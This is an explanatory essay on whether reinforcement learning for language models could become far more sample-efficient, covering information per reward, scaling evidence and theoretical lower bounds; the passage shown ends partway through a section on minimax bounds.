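# Whether reinforcement learning could become far more sample-efficient, and what that would change in assessments of AI risk

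## What sample efficiency means and what would count as a paradigm shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts and receives a score, and a training procedure then makes high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and StarCraft, to control robots and, more recently, to make large language models better at mathematics and programming. Its best-known weakness is that it usually needs far more trials than a person would.

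A learner is sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of performance with few samples, where a sample is one unit of experience. Whether a new method is "ten times more sample-efficient" can depend on what counts as a unit, how much computation the learner may spend on each one, and what it knew at the start.

### One coding task

Suppose a language model has to fix a bug in a software project. It reads the bug report, opens files, edits code, runs commands and submits a patch. A test program then runs the patched code and returns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail. The test program can be very simple. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints one that is about 25 lines long. It copies the candidate code into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds.

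One complete attempt, from bug report to reward, is an episode (also called a "rollout" or "trajectory" in papers on language models). The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. Here it is a neural network that gives each possible next action a probability, based on everything that has happened so far in the episode. The network computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

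Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained an agent of this kind, with 14 billion weights, at most 50 actions per episode and 3,472 programming tasks. Their baseline is a policy gradient method, which makes the actions in well-rewarded episodes more likely. The direction in which it moves the weights is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability of the action taken at step t in situation sₜ, R for the reward of the episode, and b for a baseline to compare it with. In a popular version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same task several times and b is the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so every action in the two successes gets a push of +0.75 and every action in the six failures a push of −0.25.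 A sensible search early in a failed attempt gets the same push as the later edit that broke the patch. If all eight attempts fail, every push is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. After 24,000 episodes of such training, the agent solved 36.4% of the 500 real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against roughly 23% for untrained agents built on the same model.

Training of this sort comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three kinds of training that follow pretraining. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer requests, preference tuning fits it to human tastes, and the newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer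 is right.

The check is only as reliable as the tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A wrong program that passes earns the reward every time, so a method that learns quickly from reward may quickly learn the wrong program. Any figure for sample efficiency therefore needs a measure of performance separate from the training reward.

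*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes on-policy from off-policy episodes by when training uses them. An episode is on-policy if training uses it in the same round in which the current policy produced it, and off-policy if training reuses it in a later round, after the policy has changed. Off-policy learning can also use episodes from other systems. Plain policy gradient methods are on-policy and discard each batch after use, which is one obvious source of waste. But reusing old episodes can also cause problems, because they reflect choices that the current policy might no longer make.

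The other distinction is whether a method uses a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen after an action. For the coding agent, this could be a network that predicts what the tests would print without running them. Model-based reinforcement learning uses such a predictor for planning or imagined practice, and model-free learning doesn't. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes model-based methods as often more sample-efficient, provided that the predictions are good. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives theoretical support for this. It reports that model-based algorithms can reach the statistical optimum even where samples are scarcest, though they need more memory and computation, while many classical model-free methods miss it in some settings.

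### Four quantities that look alike

People who speak of the "data" or the "cost" of reinforcement learning may have any of four things in mind.

- Environment samples are the learner's own experience, counted either in single actions (environment steps) or in whole episodes.
- Human labels are what people supply: judgements of which answer is better, worked solutions, or the correct answers and test suites against which a program checks.
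- Training tokens are the pieces of text from which the model learns, mostly in pretraining.
- Computation is the arithmetic that all this takes, in operations or in hours on a given chip.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "external" scarcity, a shortage of human supervision, from "internal" scarcity, a shortage of model-generated experience. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, and its score on a 500-problem test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. Using one problem cut the number of problems with known answers more than a thousandfold, but it saved no episodes,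 since the model made 1,024 attempts at that problem at every training step and more than a million over the run.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found a similar split within one experiment. When their model made 64 attempts at each mathematics problem instead of 5, it needed fewer problems but more computation to reach the same accuracy, particularly on problems that were hard for it. Final accuracy was about the same in both settings. Which setting was more efficient therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured in problems or in computation.

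### Fewer episodes can mean more computation

Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It can move in the opposite direction from sample efficiency. In a made-up example, methods A and B both bring the coding agent to the same pass rate.

| | Episodes needed | Computation per episode | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100,000 | 1 unit | 100,000 units |
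| Method B | 10,000 | 20 units | 200,000 units |

Method B is ten times as sample-efficient as method A but uses twice as much computation. Which is better depends on what each episode costs apart from computation. Call that cost δ, in the same units as the cost of computation. Method A then costs 100,000 + 100,000δ in total and method B costs 200,000 + 10,000δ, so B is cheaper when δ exceeds about 1.1. A is cheaper for a coding task that runs in seconds on spare processors, because δ is close to zero. If each episode wears out a robot or requires a week-long laboratory experiment, δ is large and B is much cheaper.

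*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) treats sample efficiency and compute efficiency as separate optimization problems. One minimizes the data needed to reach a target performance within a limit on computation, and the other minimizes computation within a limit on data. In simulated control tasks, data could be traded for computation by changing σ, the number of training updates per environment step. The data requirement followed the curve D ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α, where α and β are fitted constants. More updates per sample increased computation and reduced the number of samples needed, but only towards a floor, D_min. A better algorithm would shift the whole curve, whereas raising σ only moves along it, using more computation to save samples.

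World models also often gain sample efficiency by using more computation. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave two agents the same 10 million environment steps, and the one that planned with a world model took more hours to reach high scores than the model-free one.

With language models, the distinction between samples and computation blurs, because the model generates its own experience. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures computation in episodes, calculated as problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates. Using fewer episodes then saves computation unless each episode takes more computation, as it often does. For example, the new method of Li and colleagues restores the saved state of the software project at selected points in an episode, tries a different action, and plays the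 attempt out to the end to see whether the first choice mattered. It overtook ordinary training after 8,704 episodes, while ordinary training had used between 24,000 and 37,824, a reduction of 2.8 to 4.3 times. But that count leaves out the extra branches. With everything included, a full run of 24,000 episodes took 321 hours of processor time, against 188 for the ordinary method. At equal running time on the same machine, the new method still solved 41.7% of the test issues against 36.7%, but this is a much smaller improvement than the episode count alone suggests.

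### What the learner already knows

So far "learning" has meant a change in the weights. Language models can also learn in context, which means adapting to a task from material in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. When the coding agent reads an error message and corrects its next edit, it has learned from one sample, though it won't retain the lesson in the next session. Bansal and colleagues used this ability to test partly trained models, which could not reliably follow instructions, and got the best scores with eight worked examples in the prompt. In-context learning needs very few examples, but it is harder to say whether it can replace slower learning in the weights. The answer matters for continual learning, meaning lasting learning while a system is in use.

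In-context learning is fast because the model has already learned so much in pretraining. What a learner knows or assumes before it meets a new task is called its prior. A network with random weights has almost no prior. Given the bug report, it would produce random characters, never pass a test, and so never receive a reward to learn from. Wang and colleagues' model, by contrast, had a strong prior. Another problem they used as the only training example was about the pressure of wind on a sail, and before training the model could usually carry out every step except the final cube root.

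In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the prior of a model with 7 billion weights. They used a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation. They made one copy of the model more likely to solve it and another almost certain to fail, then gave the original and both copies the same reinforcement learning.

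| Starting model | Correct before training | After pass-or-fail reward | After partial credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained beforehand towards the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained beforehand away from the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The number of episodes this method needs to reach 80% on this problem depends on the model's prior and, as the last column shows, on the form of the reward. With the same algorithm and a pass-or-fail reward, the first model reached 80%, the second stalled far below, and the third made no progress. This is one problem with 128 test attempts per figure, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a second task in the same study, reproducing a film quotation, gave the same pattern. A model that produced the quotation in 3.5% of attempts learned it almost perfectly, while one that started at 0.3% ended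 at 0.7%. This is because the first of these two models initially earned a reward about once in 28 attempts, and the second about once in 320.

The same caution applies to comparisons with people, who come to any new task with years of experience behind them.

### A test for a paradigm shift

Machine learning has no agreed line between a paradigm shift and ordinary progress. A workable test is whether a new kind of learning method, rather than a tuned version of the old one, improves sample efficiency at least tenfold, with the unit of measurement, prior knowledge and target performance held fixed. The gain must also appear across many tasks and persist with bigger models and longer training.

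The tenfold threshold is a convention, but ordinary refinements fall well short of it. For example, *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a method for choosing practice problems that cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0. If their gains did not overlap, four to seven such refinements would make the field ten times more efficient without a paradigm shift. The condition about the kind of method excludes that case. Forecasters can extrapolate a run of small gains, whereas a new kind of method could arrive with little warning and lead to further gains.

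The condition about scale is there because early leads can reverse. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, runs with few attempts per problem improved fastest at first but then levelled off, while runs with many attempts kept improving and overtook them.

The first candidate, a better-tuned optimizer, would not count as a paradigm shift, though tuning can do a surprising amount. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) changed one setting in a game-playing algorithm, the number of stored experiences in each update, from 32 to 8, and got 50% better performance and a 29% speedup. For language models, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare training recipes. Many of the details that engineers argue over, such as the order of the problems or the way of averaging the loss, mainly changed how fast a run approached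 its performance ceiling and hardly moved the ceiling. The gains in these cases are too small for a paradigm shift, and even a tenfold gain from tuning would be the wrong kind of change, although a risk assessor would have good reason to care about it.

A tenfold gain on one benchmark is harder to dismiss, because a real shift would probably first appear in this form. Researchers often compare sample-efficient algorithms on a set of 26 Atari video games with a tight limit on game frames. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) reports that algorithms built for this benchmark use fewer frames but do poorly on running time, which their designers were not trying to improve. A gain on the benchmark is evidence about games with fast, inexpensive simulators and a tight limit on frames. It is a candidate for a paradigm shift, and becomes evidence of one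 when the same method, without redesign, gives a similar gain on robots, coding agents and mathematics, and does so again with a model a hundred times larger.

The larger pretrained model is the hardest of the three cases, because a better prior does reduce the number of episodes needed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more from the same data and the same computation, though the gains shrank towards a limit as size increased. Bansal and colleagues found that their model with 4 billion weights gained no more from reinforcement learning than their model with 1 billion, and that 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text helped much more than the extra size. The two studies may both be right despite the apparent conflict, because the first measured the speed of learning and the second measured the final improvement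 over the starting point. Neither suggests that size alone will produce a tenfold gain.

The Chinchilla scaling law is a formula for the prediction error of language models. It adds together a fixed floor, a term that shrinks as the model grows and a term that shrinks as the data grow. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that an infinitely large model would remove only the model-size term, which would cut the data needed for the same error by a factor of only about ten. That figure is for training tokens and might not hold for episodes. In any case, a larger model trained in the old way fails the condition about kind, because it reduces the number of episodes by using more tokens and computation in pretraining. The original step from random weights to pretrained ones is much more plausibly a paradigm shift than any later increase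 in model size.

Two questions remain. The first is whether a shift that meets all four conditions is likely. The second is whether such a shift would raise AI capabilities fast enough to cause a fast takeoff (a passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it within months or less), and which estimates of risk would have to change.

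## How much today's reinforcement learning learns from each attempt

Whether a tenfold gain is likely depends partly on how much of the information in each attempt today's methods leave unused. The coding agent described above may read files, run commands and write edits for 10,000 tokens before it receives a single reward of 1 or 0, which conveys at most one bit of information. By some estimates, a language model gets between a thousand and a million times less information from reinforcement learning than from the same amount of pretraining. The arithmetic behind these estimates is sound, but people disagree about what follows from it, because reinforcement learning has improved language models quickly.

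### The information in one reward

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that an event of probability q has happened gives −log₂ q bits, so surprising news carries more information than expected news. Suppose the agent passes a task with probability p, its pass rate. A pass then gives −log₂ p bits and a fail gives −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average per episode:

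H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per episode | Millionths of a bit per token, over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.47 | 47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.01 | 1 |

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, which it reaches when the agent passes 50% of the time. The information falls equally as the pass rate moves toward 0% or 100%, so an agent that passes 99% of the time gets as little per episode as one that passes 1% of the time. For products that need to be reliable, this means that gaining the last few percentage points takes many episodes if the agent learns from passes and fails alone.

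At low pass rates, most of the information comes from the rare passes, which makes learning erratic as well as slow. In a batch of 100 attempts, an agent with a 50% pass rate will pass about 50 times, give or take 5. An agent with a 1% pass rate will pass about once, give or take one, and 37% of its batches will contain no passes. The size and direction of each update then depend heavily on luck. GRPO, the group method described earlier, has the same problem. With eight attempts per task and a 1% pass rate, about 92% of groups consist entirely of fails and contribute nothing to the update. At a 50% pass rate, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted.

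Pretraining avoids the problem because it shows the model the right answer. Suppose a model accurately gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Seeing the true word gives it 1.30 bits on average. If it instead samples a guess from those probabilities and is told only whether the guess is right, it gets 0.89 bits on average. The answer is always at least as informative as the verdict on a guess, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. The gap is much larger with more options. An untrained network choosing among 100,000 equally likely tokens would get 16.6 bits from seeing the right one and about 0.0002 bits from a verdict on its guess. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right token at least once.

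### A thousand to a million times less than pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, turned this into an estimate for leading language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Early in pretraining, a model can learn up to about 16 bits from each token. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11. For most of pretraining it is nearer 3 bits, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

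Ord assumed that a long chain of reasoning in reinforcement learning runs to more than 10,000 tokens, based on published figures for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. That gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, or about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. The rate is even lower for agents on longer tasks. OpenAI's o3 model could complete half of a set of tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and Ord guessed that each attempt used around a million tokens. Training on such tasks would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning makes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information available per hour of training than pretraining does.

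*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an estimate at the lower end. For episodes of a few thousand tokens, it estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning. In one of its experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards could contain at most about 320,000 bits. The paper also notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes. At one bit each, those rewards would total about two-thirds of a megabyte.

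These figures are all upper limits, and a model may learn much less. To check whether pretraining comes near its limit, Ord compared the assumed size of GPT-4 with the length of its training text. The weights could store about 3 bits per token of text, which matches the estimate of how much information each token offers. But this is weak evidence, because a network may store less than its capacity allows. Ord also points out that a reward with partial credit could carry more than one bit, and that much of what pretraining teaches has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

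Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has succeeded despite getting so little information from each attempt because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and that the shortage of information appears as a lack of breadth. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Results with language models fit this guess only loosely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Narrow training can evidently improve other skills, but not yet reliably.

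### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines how much performance improves with more computation, rather than the theoretical quantity of information per token. The main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, as the amount of reinforcement learning increases. The other shows the score as inference increases. Inference is the computation the finished model uses to answer, mostly by writing longer chains of reasoning. A later chart extends the first to o3.

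| What increased | By how much | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | about 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | about 33% to 66% |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% |

The horizontal axes are logarithmic and the points lie roughly on straight lines, so each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of percentage points. That is about 30 points for inference and about half that for reinforcement learning. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes two tenfold increases in computation for inference, or 100 times more, and four for reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times more.

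The figure of 10,000 changes a lot with small differences in how the charts are read. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, slightly more than half the rate for inference, which makes the required increase about 4,300 times. The longer chart gives about 7,400 times. The finding that reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases as inference is therefore better supported than the figure of 10,000. Ord found the same ratio when comparing models. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 reached the same scores using about a third of the tokens.

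Ord then extended the estimate to whole generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier studies put the equivalent increase in inference at about 1,000 times, or three tenfold steps. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many steps, which makes 1,000,000 times. The gains up to 2025 were affordable only because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If it goes from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, the total bill rises by less than a tenth. Once the two cost the same, as they apparently did for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In the October 2025 web version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from cheap scaling, but by November allowed for one or two.

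In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, and that more inference is often the cheaper option when a model can already solve a task. But it treats the figure of 10,000 with caution, because Ord took the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on their horizontal axes. The objection about the axes is weaker now that Ord's November version includes an OpenAI chart that gives the relative amounts of computation and confirms the hundredfold range, but the objection about the small number of points still holds.

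Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, performance improved more than twice as steeply with a newer training recipe as with GRPO, although both runs used much less computation than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economize while reinforcement learning was a small part of its budget. If the slope can double within a year or two, extending the o1 and o3 curves across six orders of magnitude gives only weak evidence about later systems.

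Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones. This answers Ord's worry about the cost of using models, but it doesn't show that they learn more from each attempt.

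### Why the slope might be shallow

A constant disadvantage in information can't by itself explain the poor scaling, which Ord suggests is due to the lack of information. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but have the same slope. A shallower slope means that, relative to pretraining, the model learns less and less from each unit of computation as training goes on.

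Longer attempts would make performance rise more slowly with computation. During R1-Zero's training, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, n, then total computation grows as n², and the logarithm of n grows half as fast as the logarithm of computation. If performance rises with the logarithm of n, its slope against the logarithm of computation is then half what it would be with attempts of constant length. This could account for part of the gap between reinforcement learning and pretraining. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases in computation for the same improvement.

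The value of a new method also depends on whether it changes the curve's position or its slope. A method that needed a tenth of the episodes, at the same computation per episode, would shift the curve to the left by a factor of ten. On Ord's reading of the o1 charts, that shift is worth about 15 points on AIME, or as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. This gain is substantial but happens once, whereas a method that made the slope steeper would gain more with every further increase in computation.

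Straight lines on these charts can't continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling can depend on details unrelated to information. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

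A straight line fits the middle of an S-shaped curve almost as well as the curve itself does, so early results can't show where scores will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 training steps of two runs, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run on mathematics and code levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The predictions were less reliable on coding and planning tasks than on mathematics. Because the two formulas' predictions can diverge within a doubling of computation, neither is a safe guide to the effect of increasing it 10,000 times.

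### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from poor to good on a task within tens to thousands of training steps, much faster than one would expect from the information argument. Pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten steps. The most convincing explanation is that the few bits in a reward concern the goal itself. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a program works or a proof is valid. If the tests are good, nearly all the information in a test result is about whether the program works.

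*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) describes how reinforcement learning separates useful features of a model's attempts from irrelevant ones. The model attempts a problem several times. Features that help it succeed occur more often in the rewarded attempts, so their effects add up over many attempts, while irrelevant features occur about equally often in rewarded and unrewarded attempts and cancel out. A model that imitates a worked solution has no such comparison, so it must learn the incidental phrasing along with the useful steps.

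One experiment tested how small a change to a model could still improve its reasoning. Researchers froze a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights and trained only a handful of added numbers, using fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the network. With 13 of these numbers, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised the score to only 83%, and imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. On a harder group of six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from adjusting all the weights.

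The final change to the model consisted of thirteen numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits. The model made about 90,000 attempts during the GSM8K training, and each reward carries about 0.8 bits at a pass rate of 76% and 0.4 bits at 91%. The rewards therefore contained roughly 40,000 to 70,000 bits, a few hundred times more than the final change could hold, so a shortage of information did not limit learning in this case. The calculation also suggests that a learner that used each reward perfectly might have needed far fewer attempts, though it doesn't show how to build one. Part of the result may be peculiar to Qwen, which had possibly seen similar problems in pretraining. A Llama model needed larger changes for the same results.

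Counting training steps also makes reinforcement learning look faster than it is. A step is one update of the weights, and it can use many attempts. In the experiments of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, each step used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or 8,192 attempts in total. Ten steps therefore take more than 80,000 attempts, and the full 200 steps take about 1.6 million. Learning a skill in ten steps is impressive compared with pretraining, but no person needs 80,000 attempts to improve at a kind of mathematics problem they can already sometimes solve.

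### Does the model have to succeed already?

The main objection to this optimistic account is that a few well-aimed bits of information are enough only when the model is already close to the goal. If the model never passes, the rewards carry no information. A very low pass rate can be almost as bad, as Clay and colleagues' experiment with the film quotation showed.

Other forms of training after pretraining face a similar barrier. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all of a model's weights failed to add missing basic skills in retrieval and reasoning unless it went on for about as long as pretraining. Models with 8 billion weights needed a trillion tokens of training before they began to make even the simplest two-step inferences without writing out the steps. The paper recommends including examples of reasoning from early in pretraining.

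Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. A common test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If training only makes the model use its most common approaches more often, it should solve more problems with one attempt, but no more, or even fewer, with a thousand. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found this pattern on most of their mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which their Qwen model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the share solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

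The second result doesn't prove that the model learned new strategies. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training. The researchers also compared the approaches the model used before and after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in 16 answers by the original model to the same question. But a sample of 16 is small enough that an approach the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time.

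Chess allows a cleaner test because one can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single correct solution. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones. This helps explain why the larger models improved when given one attempt per puzzle but hardly at all when given 16.

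So the objection holds in a weaker form. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model that usually succeeds, but the model must succeed often enough for some successes to appear among the attempts a developer can run. Developers can often arrange this by starting with easier problems or by giving partial credit, which let the unmodified model succeed in Clay and colleagues' experiment. In games, a program that plays against itself always faces an equal opponent, so it wins about half the time and each result gives close to one bit of information (if draws are rare).

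Shen and colleagues also measured how much the starting point matters. They combined different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning in models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, and fitted a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt. L is the model's prediction error after pretraining, N its number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation used for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that computation. f(L) is the performance at the reference amount, and it rises as the prediction error falls. g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and more weakly with model size. Better pretraining therefore raises both the performance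 at the reference amount and the gain from each tenfold increase.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a language model with 1 billion weights on mathematical text, using 14 versions with between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The law describes only the part of the curve before performance levels off, and nobody has tested it on models as large as those that leading companies use. Within that range, the same algorithm learns faster on a better-prepared model, which undermines any single figure, including Ord's, for how much reinforcement learning gets out of its data. The law also gives a reason to expect a shift in computation toward reinforcement learning, because the fitted optimal share rises with total computation, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million.

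## Which limits bind every algorithm

Some of the inefficiency in today's reinforcement learning comes from the methods, and better methods could remove it. But some tasks would take any learner many samples. Theorists distinguish the two by proving lower bounds. A lower bound gives a number of samples that every algorithm, including those nobody has invented, needs on at least one task in a given class. The known lower bounds leave room for very large gains, but they restrict where those gains can come from.

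### A lock with a million codes

A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has 1,000,000 possible codes. Suppose it opens only for the full code and gives no other sign of progress, and the learner has no reason to prefer one code to another. The best strategy is to try the codes in any order without repeating one. The right code is equally likely to come anywhere in that order, so this takes about 500,000 attempts on average. Guessing at random with repeats takes 1,000,000 on average, so remembering past attempts halves the average, and no algorithm can reduce it further.

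Now suppose each dial clicks when it shows the right digit. The learner can then solve one dial at a time. Each dial takes between 1 and 10 attempts, or 5.5 on average, so all six take about 33. The 15,000-fold difference comes from the feedback, since the learner is no cleverer than before.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves a general limit for tasks without randomness. If there are A possible actions at each of T steps, then for every algorithm there is a task on which it needs about Aᵀ/2 episodes to have an even chance of finding the best policy. For a combination lock with six dials of ten digits each, A is 10 and T is 6, which gives about 500,000 episodes.

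### The counting bound

Because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, there is a minimum number of episodes for any given choice among policies. Suppose that exactly one of M policies is right, that all are equally likely beforehand, and that the learner sees only whether each episode passed or failed. After n episodes it has seen one of 2ⁿ possible sequences of results, so it can arrive at no more than 2ⁿ different answers. If M is larger than 2ⁿ, it will miss some of the policies. To be sure of finding the right one, it needs

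n ≥ log₂ M

episodes. With fewer, its chance of being right is at most 2ⁿ/M.

Finding the lock's code among 1,000,000 possibilities requires log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9, bits of information, so at one bit per attempt the minimum is 20 attempts. If the lock displayed whether the code was higher or lower than each guess, 20 attempts would be enough, because each guess could rule out half the remaining codes. The ordinary lock takes about 500,000 attempts on average because nearly every attempt fails, and an expected failure provides little information (about 0.00002 bits on the first attempt).

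*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses a more general result, Fano's lemma, which also covers noisy data and learners that sometimes make mistakes. To tell M candidates apart reliably, a learner needs information of order log M, whatever form the data take. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead estimates how many practice problems are enough to guarantee similar performance on new ones. That number grows roughly in proportion to the trained policy's compressed size in bits.

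The counting bound is far too low to explain today's inefficiency. A 208-bit change made a model better at school mathematics. The bound for that change is at most 208 episodes, but the training used about 90,000.

### The best method on the worst problem

Most learners see more than a pass or a fail, because they can observe what happens after each action. The best-known limit for this case is a minimax bound, which gives the number of samples that the best possible algorithm needs on the worst problem in a class. For finite decision problems with a simulator, it is of order

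SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

- S is the number of states, or situations the learner can be in, and A is the number of actions available in each.
- γ, the discount factor, is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so γ = 0.99 means a horizon of about 100 steps.
- ε is the acceptable error, measured in total discounted reward. Each step pays between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).
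- A sample is one query to the simulator. The learner picks any state and action, and the simulator returns a next state at random, with the same probabilities as the real environment.

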